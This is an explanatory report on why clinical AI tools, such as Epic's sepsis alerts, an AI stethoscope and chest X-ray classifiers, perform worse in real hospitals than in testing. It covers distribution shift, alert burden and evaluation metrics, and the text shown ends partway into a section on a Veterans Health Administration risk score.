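# Recurring deployment conditions behind AI failures in medicine and other high-risk settings

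## Deployment conditions and how failure is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help doctors read scans, predict which patients will deteriorate and decide whom to refer. Related systems steer cars. Developers normally test a system on data they already hold, before anyone relies on it. In actual use, the patients and equipment are different, the people using the system have other work to do, and it often performs worse than it did in testing.

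An AI stethoscope records 15 seconds of heart sounds and a basic electrocardiogram (ECG, a trace of the heart's electrical activity), and software checks them for signs that the heart is pumping weakly. In *Automated Detection of Reduced Ejection Fraction Using an ECG-Enabled Digital Stethoscope*, a test on a large cohort, the software detected 77.5% of the patients with a weak heart and correctly cleared 78.3% of the rest. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) gave this kind of stethoscope to 96 randomly chosen British general practices and compared them with 109 that carried on as before. Over 12 months, the practices with the device found no more heart failure than the others (rate ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02).

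The algorithm still worked. Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, reports that doctors used the device inconsistently, partly because it added steps to an appointment and connected poorly with the electronic record. After a year, 70% of the surgeries that had the stethoscope had stopped using it or rarely used it, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026). The trial recorded 12,725 examinations among 701,933 registered patients, fewer than two per hundred. With so little use, even an excellent device could hardly have changed the total number of heart failure diagnoses. Patients examined with the stethoscope were diagnosed with heart failure nearly twice as often as other patients, but doctors chose whom to examine, so differences between the patients may explain some of that gap.

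### What counts as a deployment condition

A deployment condition is a feature of the setting where people use a system (patients, data, equipment, workflow, time available) that can change how well the system works. In the stethoscope trial, the extra steps and the poor link to the patient record were deployment conditions, and low use was the result.

Regulators have drawn up similar lists. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices for the American market. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) says that an AI system's performance can change with changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs, health care infrastructure, user behaviour, workflow and clinical guidelines. The agency also acknowledges that the usual evidence for these devices, tests on past data and fixed benchmarks, is not designed to predict behaviour in live use. National regulators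 agree on common approaches through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) calls on developers to test the clinician and the system together under "clinically relevant conditions", rather than the device alone.

Five groups of conditions recur in the cases from medicine and driving:

- Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use. A hospital with much older patients is enough to cause it.
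- Data quality covers inputs that are missing, late, wrong or unreadable.
- Fit with the workflow is a matter of whether the system suits the order in which staff work, the software they already have open and their capacity to follow up what it finds.
- Time pressure limits how long a user can spend checking an output before acting on it.
- Sensor noise is interference or a weak signal in the measuring device, such as a loose electrode or a camera in heavy rain.

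IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft for manufacturers, includes most of these conditions in its risk lists, under names such as data drift, missing data, workflow disruption and alert fatigue. The lists record what experienced regulators believe can go wrong, but they don't include how often these problems occur.

The groups overlap. Sensor noise is technically a kind of bad data, but it begins in the hardware during measurement, so careful record-keeping afterwards will not remove it. Workflow problems and data quality problems also overlap. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation. The models were not changed after launch, yet all four performed worse than they had in testing. The decline was more closely associated with changes in which data arrived, and when,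 than with changes in the patients, so changes in how staff worked reached the models as gaps in their inputs. The study is observational and covers anonymised systems in a single organisation, so the ranking of causes may well differ elsewhere.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Write X for a model's inputs (age, blood results, the pixels of a scan) and Y for the outcome it predicts, say disease or no disease. P(X) describes how common each pattern of inputs is, P(Y) how common the disease is, and P(Y|X) how likely the disease is given a particular pattern. The joint distribution of the two splits in two ways:

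P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y)

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) and *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) both classify shifts by which of these factors changes and which stays the same.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X), stays the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, with the same diagnostic rules for both. The shift would not harm a model that had learned P(Y|X) perfectly at every age, but real models learn it well only for the kinds of patients well represented in their training data.

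In label shift, also called prior shift, the prevalence P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. During an outbreak, for example, sick patients look the same as before, but there are more of them. The model still ranks patients correctly, but its probabilities are now too low. Guan and colleagues imagine a model moving from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to one where 20% do. By Bayes' rule, every patient's odds of disease rise by a factor of (0.20/0.80) ÷ (0.10/0.90), or 2.25. If the model's probabilities were accurate in the first hospital, a patient it puts at 30% in the second has a true risk of about 49%.

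In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X), changes. Under new guidelines, the same findings may lead to a different diagnosis, or, in an example from Fernández-Narro and colleagues, a new treatment may alter the course of the disease. Concept shift is the hardest of the three to notice because, if P(X) stays the same, the incoming data look normal and the change can be detected only from new outcomes.

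(P(Y|X) also changes under label shift, as the sepsis arithmetic shows. What marks label shift out is that P(X|Y) holds still.)

When a model moves between real sites, prevalence and inputs usually change together. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 masses in the Duke University test set were malignant, against 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third dataset. Emory's patients were also younger, and those in the third dataset were older. Because both prevalence and inputs changed, it is hard to attribute the loss of accuracy between sites to either one.

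All three shifts can produce what Fernández-Narro and colleagues call silent failures, in which the system keeps making predictions without warning that its assumptions no longer hold. Guan and colleagues contrast this slow decline with "hard failure", where a single input lies far outside anything in the training data. One unreadable image or absurd laboratory value can lead the system to give a confident wrong answer. Bad data and noisy sensors often cause hard failures, which affect one patient at a time, so a monthly comparison of averages can easily miss them.

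### Sensitivity, specificity, PPV and AUROC

Most of these models produce a score, and someone sets a threshold above which the system flags the patient. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition, and it is what a clinician experiences, since a clinician sees the alerts and does not know in advance who is ill. PPV depends on prevalence as well as on the model:

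PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Take a model with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 88%, and let it screen 10,000 patients in each of two hospitals.

| Prevalence | Patients with the disease | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.4% | 640 | 384 | 1,123 | about 25% |
| 1.8% | 180 | 108 | 1,178 | about 8% |

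The same model produces about three false alarms for every real case in the first hospital and about eleven in the second. The alert burden is the number of alerts that staff must deal with, most of which are false when the disease is rare.

The figures in this example are real, but the second hospital combines figures from two health systems. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) measured 60% sensitivity, 88% specificity and 6.4% prevalence at one American health system, where the PPV was 26%. The 1.8% prevalence comes from another system in the study, where specificity was 96% and PPV was 20%. The example keeps specificity at 88% to isolate the effect of prevalence, but in practice specificity also varies between hospitals.

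*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows how far PPV can move. Across all patients, a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 87.6% and a prevalence of 3.3% gave a PPV of 14.5%, almost exactly what the formula gives. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34, yet PPV was lower in the older group, 13.7% against 22.9%. Specificity fell from 99.2% in the younger group to 67.8% in the older group, presumably because many older patients look unwell for other reasons. So a model's sensitivity and specificity can also change with the patients and the setting. In *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis of software that looks for bleeding in the skull, the sensitivity of commercial products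 was about 8% lower, in relative terms, in real-world use than in benchmark tests.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a model scores a random case above a random non-case; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because it compares one case with one non-case, it does not depend on how many of each a hospital has. That makes it convenient for comparing sites, but it also means that a model with a high AUROC can have a PPV too low for staff to tolerate. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) defend the measure against critics who call it misleading for rare diseases, but they hold that no value of AUROC is enough to label a model useful. They give the example of a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant.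 If all its probabilities were divided by 100, even a woman at extreme risk would fall below the threshold for advanced surgery, yet the AUROC would stay the same because the patients would still be ranked in the same order.

A fall in AUROC still matters because it means the model's ranking has got worse. The standard way to check for one is external validation, which tests the model on data from a place or period not used to build it. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) found 572 studies of models that predict deterioration in intensive care, of which only 84 had tested the model at another hospital. AUROC was 0.037 lower on average at the new hospital. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half the cases and rose by more than 0.05 in about one in twenty.

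### From a condition to harm

None of these measures counts injured patients. Between a bad condition and an injury lie a model's output, a person's reaction to it and a decision about care, and the chain can break at any of those points. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, divide it into five stages and suggest things to measure at each:

1. Upstream vulnerability: something is wrong before the model runs, such as missing data, a shifted population or a software change. Hospitals can track missing inputs and changes in measurement.
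2. AI behaviour: the weakness shows up as a wrong, unstable or overconfident output. Local accuracy is the measure, ideally from a silent trial, in which the system runs on live data while staff cannot see its output.
3. Human and workflow response: staff accept the output, question it, delay it or ignore it. Alert burden, the time staff need to verify an output and how often they follow wrong advice all belong here.
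4. Decision or system effect: tests, referrals, treatment or waiting times change.
5. Downstream harm: a patient suffers injury or delay, loses fair access to care or has private data exposed. Sebin and Karaman Sebin also count a burden on staff once it is heavy enough to degrade care.

A wrong output may do no harm if someone stops it at the third stage. A doctor who recognises a false positive loses only a minute, but an unrecognised one can lead to a scan, a biopsy and weeks of worry, and take up an appointment that another patient needed. In the stethoscope trial, a blood test or heart scan showed that two-thirds of the people the device flagged for suspected heart failure did not have it, according to Digital Health. These errors were caught before treatment, but the people flagged still had the extra test and whatever anxiety came with it.

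Correct outputs can also cause harm that an accuracy test would not detect. Suppose a clinic lowers its referral threshold to catch more disease, and every extra referral is justified. If specialists cannot absorb the volume, waiting times lengthen for everyone, including patients already in the queue. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe another case, in which clinicians are expected to verify a system's outputs but lack the time or authority to do so.

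The pathway is a way to trace events, though Sebin and Karaman Sebin acknowledge that real events branch, repeat and skip stages. They chose literature to illustrate it rather than searching systematically, and nobody has yet tested prospectively whether hospitals that adopt its controls injure fewer patients. The pathway is most useful for checking which stage a study's evidence reaches. A study that reports a lower AUROC at a new hospital reaches the second stage, and an experiment in which doctors follow bad advice on written cases reaches the third. Neither shows that a patient was injured. For the fifth stage, Sebin and Karaman Sebin ask hospitals to count harms and near misses (events that would have caused harm had someone not intervened) per exposure, which requires knowing how many times people used the system.

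## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

About one in three patients who die in an American hospital has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Treatment works best early, when the signs are still vague and a fast pulse with a slight fever may indicate sepsis or something minor. More than half of US hospitals use electronic health records from Epic Systems, which also supplies the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that estimates each inpatient's risk of sepsis. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Emily Barey of Epic says such a program is useful because clinicians look after several patients at once and may miss a developing pattern, while the software checks the record continuously.

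The first version of Epic's sepsis model came out in 2018. It is a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. The penalty keeps the weights small, so that quirks of the training data have less effect. Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Every 15 to 20 minutes, the software computes a new score between 0 and 100 from the data then in the patient's record. When the score crosses a threshold set by the hospital, an alert in the record prompts the clinician to consider treatment. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) puts Epic's recommended threshold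 for this version at 5 to 8. The University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

### The first version at the University of Michigan

In 2021 researchers at the university published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their medical centre. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that, at a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts on 18% of all patients but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

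The most relevant number for an early warning is how many patients with sepsis it flags who have not received antibiotics in time. Healthcare Innovation reports that the model flagged 183 such patients, 7% of all those with sepsis. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to how Epic defined its target. Epic counted every case that a hospital billed as sepsis, and billing habits vary between hospitals and departments. It also dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. A model trained on such data learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it, and learns nothing about the cases they miss. The two sides had measured against different definitions, and the University of Michigan reports that Singh did not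 accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong.

Epic replied that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up, without the tuning a hospital should do first, and with a low threshold that would suit a rapid response team but not ward staff. It also pointed to the 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The reply is partly fair, since different users can reasonably want different thresholds. But the researchers' threshold of 6 is within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one could only have missed more cases. The choice of threshold also doesn't affect AUROC, so this part of the reply doesn't change the study's result of 0.63.

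### Doctors' suspicions among the inputs

The first version's inputs included antibiotic orders. Patients with sepsis get antibiotics, so the orders correlate with the condition, but a doctor who orders them already suspects an infection. When the order raises the score past the threshold, the doctor receives an alert about a patient he or she has just begun to treat. Researchers call this label leakage, meaning that the inputs contain information about the outcome being predicted.

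Kamran and colleagues measured the effect in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. They scored the same model three times, with an earlier cut-off each time. They counted orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or lactate (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis) as signs of treatment.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
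| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the earliest cut-off, which is closest to what a clinician needs, the model ranked patients no better than chance. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the formal criteria, so a warning issued before the criteria are met often still comes too late to give them new information. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some inputs encode clinicians' suspicion "perhaps unintentionally", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

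Leakage probably explains only part of the Epic model's 0.15 drop in AUROC. Early in a stay the record holds less data, so any model would do worse. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no input that depended on a doctor's orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they excluded predictions made after the first sign of treatment. If that 0.09 drop is roughly the effect of predicting earlier, leakage accounts for the other 0.06 of the Epic model's drop, a bit less than half. The exclusion may also be slightly too strict, since some lactate tests are routine and don't show that anyone suspected sepsis.

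### Nine hospitals and a pandemic

Michigan is a single, highly specialised centre. A later study compared the first version's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse at hospitals where patients more often had sepsis, several illnesses or cancer. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, give the figures for each hospital. AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two with the lowest rates, both under 5%.

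AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so something that accompanies a high sepsis rate must be lowering it. The researchers suggested that sepsis is hard to distinguish from the other conditions very sick patients have. On a cancer ward, for example, many patients without sepsis also have abnormal blood counts and fevers. The researchers concluded that such models may be most useful in hospitals whose patients are less severely ill, although sepsis is most common among the severely ill. The pattern is loose, though. One hospital with a sepsis rate of 6.5% had an AUROC of only 0.60, and nine hospitals are too few to separate the effect of cancer from that of multiple illness.

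COVID-19 changed each hospital's patients within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, using a threshold of 6 and counting at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 10,159 inpatients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 inpatients and 1,363 alerts a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

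Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, which alone would raise the percentage. But having fewer healthy patients cannot increase the number of alerts, which rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Most of the extra alerts presumably came from newly admitted patients. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so some of those alerts may have been correct, but hospitals had designed their sepsis response around bacterial infection and had few staff to spare. At Michigan, nurses reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission.

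### Version 2

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it had begun work on a new version in February 2021 (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*), and it released that version in 2022. The company adopted Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition, which requires both suspected infection and organ dysfunction. It also began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own patients before use, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Epic replaced the regression with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones.

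In a 2026 study of 227,091 encounters at four health systems, Wong and colleagues ran the old version in the background on the same patients as the new one, so the comparison is unusually direct. The new version was better at every site and every threshold. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. When both were set to catch 60% of cases, the positive predictive value was 13% to 26% for the new version and 7% to 14% for the old.

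It also does better on the test that the first version failed. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, lactate or a culture, AUROC fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis, based on a silent trial at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system that had trained the model on its own records. One of the paper's results seems at odds with this, because AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 before the first lactate order, though that is still far better than chance.

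This result is what one would expect if the critics had found real causes. They had objected to the use of billing codes, the way Epic timed the onset of sepsis and poor transfer between hospitals, and Epic addressed all three. But Epic also changed the algorithm, and all four sites had fitted the new version to local data, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. The Michigan study was not the only reason for the changes, since Epic had started work on them some months before it appeared. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one, which lacks these changes.

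The new definition is also circular. A case counts as sepsis only if the patient had a culture order and antibiotics, so the data omit cases that everybody missed. Alerts may also prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which would help create the cases that the model is then credited with predicting. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the launch, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely.

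### Why one threshold cannot serve every hospital

To compare sites on equal terms, Wong and colleagues looked up the score at which version 2 caught 60% of sepsis cases in each.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Score giving 60% sensitivity | PPV at that score | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
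| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan has to set its alert threshold at 14, while Emory can set it at 37. Epic recommends 25 for a first evaluation, according to Tuttle and colleagues. If both hospitals used 25, Michigan would miss more than 40% of its cases. Emory would catch more than 60%, but with more false alarms than it would have at 37.

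The score is not a probability, so a patient at 25 does not have a 25% risk of sepsis. Each site had also fitted the model to its own records, so a 25 at Michigan and a 25 at Emory come from somewhat different models. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, and those cases seem easier for the model to detect. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.90 for predictions made in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They attribute the lower figure in intensive care to nearly everyone there being at high risk, which leaves less difference between patients for a model to detect.

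Even a single health system may need several alert thresholds. At Mass General Brigham, the score that best balanced missed cases against false alarms was 9 for all encounters and 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. At 18, more than a third of those admissions would still have triggered an alert.

Epic's sepsis scores are erratic in the first hour unless the record already contains a complete blood count result, and Epic advises hospitals to disregard these erratic scores. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a result. The number of patients excluded depends partly on how quickly a hospital draws blood and runs the test. At Michigan, the exclusion removed 30% of all sepsis cases, so an alert setting that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of the total.

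### Counting patients, counting predictions

Version 2 produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays a week has hundreds of scores, and evaluators have to choose which ones to judge. Tuttle and colleagues made this choice in two ways for 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston, where the model was running in silent mode without local training.

The per-patient analysis used one score from each hospitalisation. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for the others it was the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86. The per-prediction analysis covered each stay hour by hour, using the highest score from the previous two hours to predict whether sepsis would follow within the next eight. Averaging the hourly results gave an AUROC of 0.62. PPV fell from 14.5% to about 4%, which means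 the number of false alerts per true alert rose from six to 24.

Tuttle and colleagues think the per-patient figure overstates performance. Picking the best score before onset requires knowing when onset came, which no clinician knows at the time. It also ignores any earlier false alarms for the same patient. Patients without sepsis went home after a median of 4.7 hours, so they had little time to trigger a false alarm, whereas those with sepsis stayed for almost seven days.

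Many hospitals let staff mute a patient's alerts for some hours after dismissing one. When the researchers also accounted for this by muting alerts for eight hours after each one fired, AUROC dropped to 0.53.

Muting alerts after a false alarm can hide a later, correct one. In a hypothetical case, a patient arrives at 9 a.m. in pain, with a racing pulse. The score crosses 25, and a nurse checks, finds no infection and dismisses the alert, which mutes further alerts until 5 p.m. At 2 p.m. the patient's blood pressure begins to fall and the score climbs to 60, but alerts are still muted. By 4 p.m. the patient has sepsis. This could be fairly common, because false alerts cluster at the start of a stay. At Tufts, 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. Tuttle and colleagues believe that patients who go on to develop sepsis are especially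 likely to have had an early false alert.

The danger from muting alerts is real, but an AUROC of 0.53 is a doubtful measure of it. AUROC measures how well scores rank patients without reference to any threshold, whereas muting affects alerts, which exist only once a hospital has set a threshold. Calculating an AUROC with muting therefore requires a decision about how to treat the muted hours. Excluding them also removes the patients with the highest scores, so the ranking of the rest will tend to look poor. Counting them as hours without an alert records a series of misses for a patient whom the model correctly flagged at noon and who developed sepsis at five, even though the ward had a warning at noon. A better measure of the harm would be the share of sepsis patients who had no useful alert before onset, with and without muting.

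A milder problem with the 0.62 is that it weights each hour's result by the number of patients observed, not the number who develop sepsis. Nearly three-quarters of the sepsis cases came in the first 12 hours, yet later hours with hardly any cases still affect the average. One patient with a persistently high score can also add a new false alert every hour, which makes the 24-to-one ratio look worse than what staff would see if repeat alerts were muted. Dutta and colleagues, also looking eight hours ahead from each prediction, found an AUROC of 0.84. Unlike the Tufts model, theirs was trained locally, so the averaging method may explain only part of the gap. Tuttle and colleagues accept that neither way of counting is conclusive.

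The two 2026 studies have different implications for what hospitals should do. Wong and colleagues recommend muting because, in their simulation, an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts, although it did not improve their accuracy. Without muting, staff would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. A hospital could keep most of the reduction in alerts and lose fewer useful warnings by allowing a new alert during the silence if the score rose sharply again, but neither study tested that.

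### Sepsis Watch at four Ohio emergency departments

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina has used its own model, Sepsis Watch, since November 2018. It is a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's measurements in the order they arrive. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) applied it to 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. Duke had trained the model on records from 2014 and 2015, and the Ohio encounters dated from 2020 and 2021. Its AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960, so a sepsis model can still distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it in a different state, in a different kind of hospital and during a pandemic.

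The preprint of the same work, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* by Valan, Prakash and colleagues, gives the results by site. When each site's threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, the department with the highest AUROC (0.960) had the lowest PPV, at 16% compared with 20% to 24% elsewhere. Only about 1% of its patients had sepsis, and this low prevalence reduced the PPV more than the model's better ranking of patients raised it.

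These results also include an eight-hour mute, yet they differ strikingly from those at Tufts. The scoring rules probably explain much of the difference. Valan and colleagues counted an alert as correct if sepsis followed within 12 hours. Because that window is longer than the mute, the first alert still counted as correct if sepsis began while later alerts were muted. The Tufts team looked only eight hours ahead, the same length as its mute.

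Valan and colleagues' study does not establish that Duke's model is better than Epic's, because it did not test the two on the same patients. It evaluated only the first 36 hours of encounters that began in an emergency department, where Epic's second version also does well (0.90 at Mass General Brigham). The model's inputs include medication that staff had given, and the study did not cut off predictions at the first sign of treatment, so some of the leakage that Kamran and colleagues found in Epic's first version could be present here too. The study used past data, and no one in Ohio saw or acted on an alert. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* describes a difficulty with retraining the model at Duke, where staff do act on alerts. Alerts may prompt staff to act on patients who do not go on to develop sepsis, and retraining has to account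 for how those actions affect the data.

### Epic's other tools, and what happened to patients

Sepsis may simply be hard to predict. Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 independent studies of Epic's prediction tools and pooled the results for each tool that had more than one study. The first sepsis model had a pooled AUROC of 0.65. The tool that predicts deterioration on the ward scored 0.79, close to the 0.80 pooled from Epic's own sites. The readmission tool scored 0.70 against 0.73, and the tool that estimates the risk of death, to guide end-of-life care, scored 0.76 against 0.89. The tool that predicts missed appointments scored 0.62, where Epic had reported 0.77. The shortfall across these last four tools ranged from 0.01 to 0.15, and results for the same tool varied a great deal between sites.

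TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports Epic's response that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models and that its current sepsis model allows local training. The objection is sound for sepsis, because all the pooled sepsis results come from version 1. They also come from few places. Nine of the 11 entries are the hospitals in the nine-hospital study, and the other two are both from Michigan and cover overlapping periods, so some patients are probably counted twice. The 0.65 is a reasonable summary of how version 1 performs, and many hospitals still run that version, but it is weak evidence about version 2.

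Almost all of this evidence concerns accuracy rather than patient outcomes. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests better outcomes with Epic's model, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower once the alert was in use. The study identified sepsis from billing codes, and a campaign against sepsis leads staff to diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment does not improve. Kamran and colleagues cite another study, in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when the hospital used the first version of the model.

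## Models moved between hospitals or left unchanged for years

When a sepsis alert performed poorly, the hospital, its patients and sometimes the model version had all changed at once. Studies of chest X-ray classifiers come closer to isolating the effect of changing hospitals. The best evidence on the effect of time comes from models that researchers left unchanged within one health system and scored year after year.

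### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to train and test neural networks to detect pneumonia. The networks could identify which hospital had taken an image. This was a useful clue to whether a patient had pneumonia, because the disease was much more common at Mount Sinai in New York than at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Radiographers put a small metal marker in the picture to show left or right. The preprint of the same work, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), notes that these markers often differed between hospitals, which made the hospital trivial to identify.

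A model can score well on pneumonia detection just by recognizing which hospital took the X-ray. Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 X-rays, 300 of them with pneumonia, and hospital B supplies 3,000, 30 of them with pneumonia. A network that reads only the hospital marker gives every image from A a risk of 30% and every image from B a risk of 1%. As a test for pneumonia, "taken at A" has a sensitivity of 91% (300 of 330) and a specificity of 81% (2,970 of 3,670). When a model gives only two different scores, its AUROC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, here 0.86. On the real combined test set from Mount Sinai and NIH, a model that used each hospital's pneumonia rate and ignored the image reached 0.861.

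Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the training images. Using the marker reduces those errors, and the calculation doesn't distinguish a marker from a shadow on the lung. A sharp metal letter is probably also easier to detect than early pneumonia. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means the model relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in its training data but has no medical connection to it.

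Calculating AUROC within each hospital would expose the shortcut, but a test on new images from the same two hospitals won't, because those images carry the same markers. In the example, every patient at A gets the same score, so the AUROC there is 0.5. At a third hospital, the marker gives no information about who is ill, and if it happens to look like A's, healthy patients start with a high score. A real network also learns something from the lungs, so its accuracy falls less than in the example.

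Besides shortcuts, according to the preprint, models can perform worse at a new hospital because hospitals differ in how they label images, which patients they include and how ill those patients are. A model trained at a single hospital can still learn shortcuts. For example, if one scanner serves intensive care and another serves outpatients, the model can learn to recognise the scanner.

The same problem was extreme in COVID-19 research. Researchers needed images quickly, so they often took images of infected patients from one source and images of other people from another. If the two groups never share a source, a model can achieve a perfect AUROC by recognising the source alone. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) warns of this confounding in computed tomography (CT) scans, especially where accuracy on internal tests is unrealistically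 high. It cites one CT model whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on a different dataset.

A model can also lose accuracy while staying at the same institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 chest X-ray model on two collections from one institution. AUROC was 0.76 on the first and 0.67 on the second, which extended 11 months further into the pandemic. The collections overlapped for most of the first year, so the passage of time can't easily explain the whole gap.

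Recent performance losses look smaller in other applications, such as software for detecting bleeding in the skull and models for intensive care. These results don't show whether today's chest X-ray classifiers still use shortcuts.

### A risk score for five million veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) calculates a Care Assessment Needs score every week for the more than five million veterans in its primary care. The score comes from a logistic regression that estimates each veteran's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. The VA converts these probabilities into percentile ranks, and several of its offices treat the top tenth as high risk.

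In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied version 2.5 of the algorithm, which the VA trained on 2016 records and put into use in January 2019. They recalculated every enrolled veteran's score each December from 2016 to 2020, using the original weights, and checked outcomes the following March. This gave them 27.8 million observations on 7.2 million people. The sensitivity figures and some of the PPVs in the table were calculated from the paper's yearly counts.

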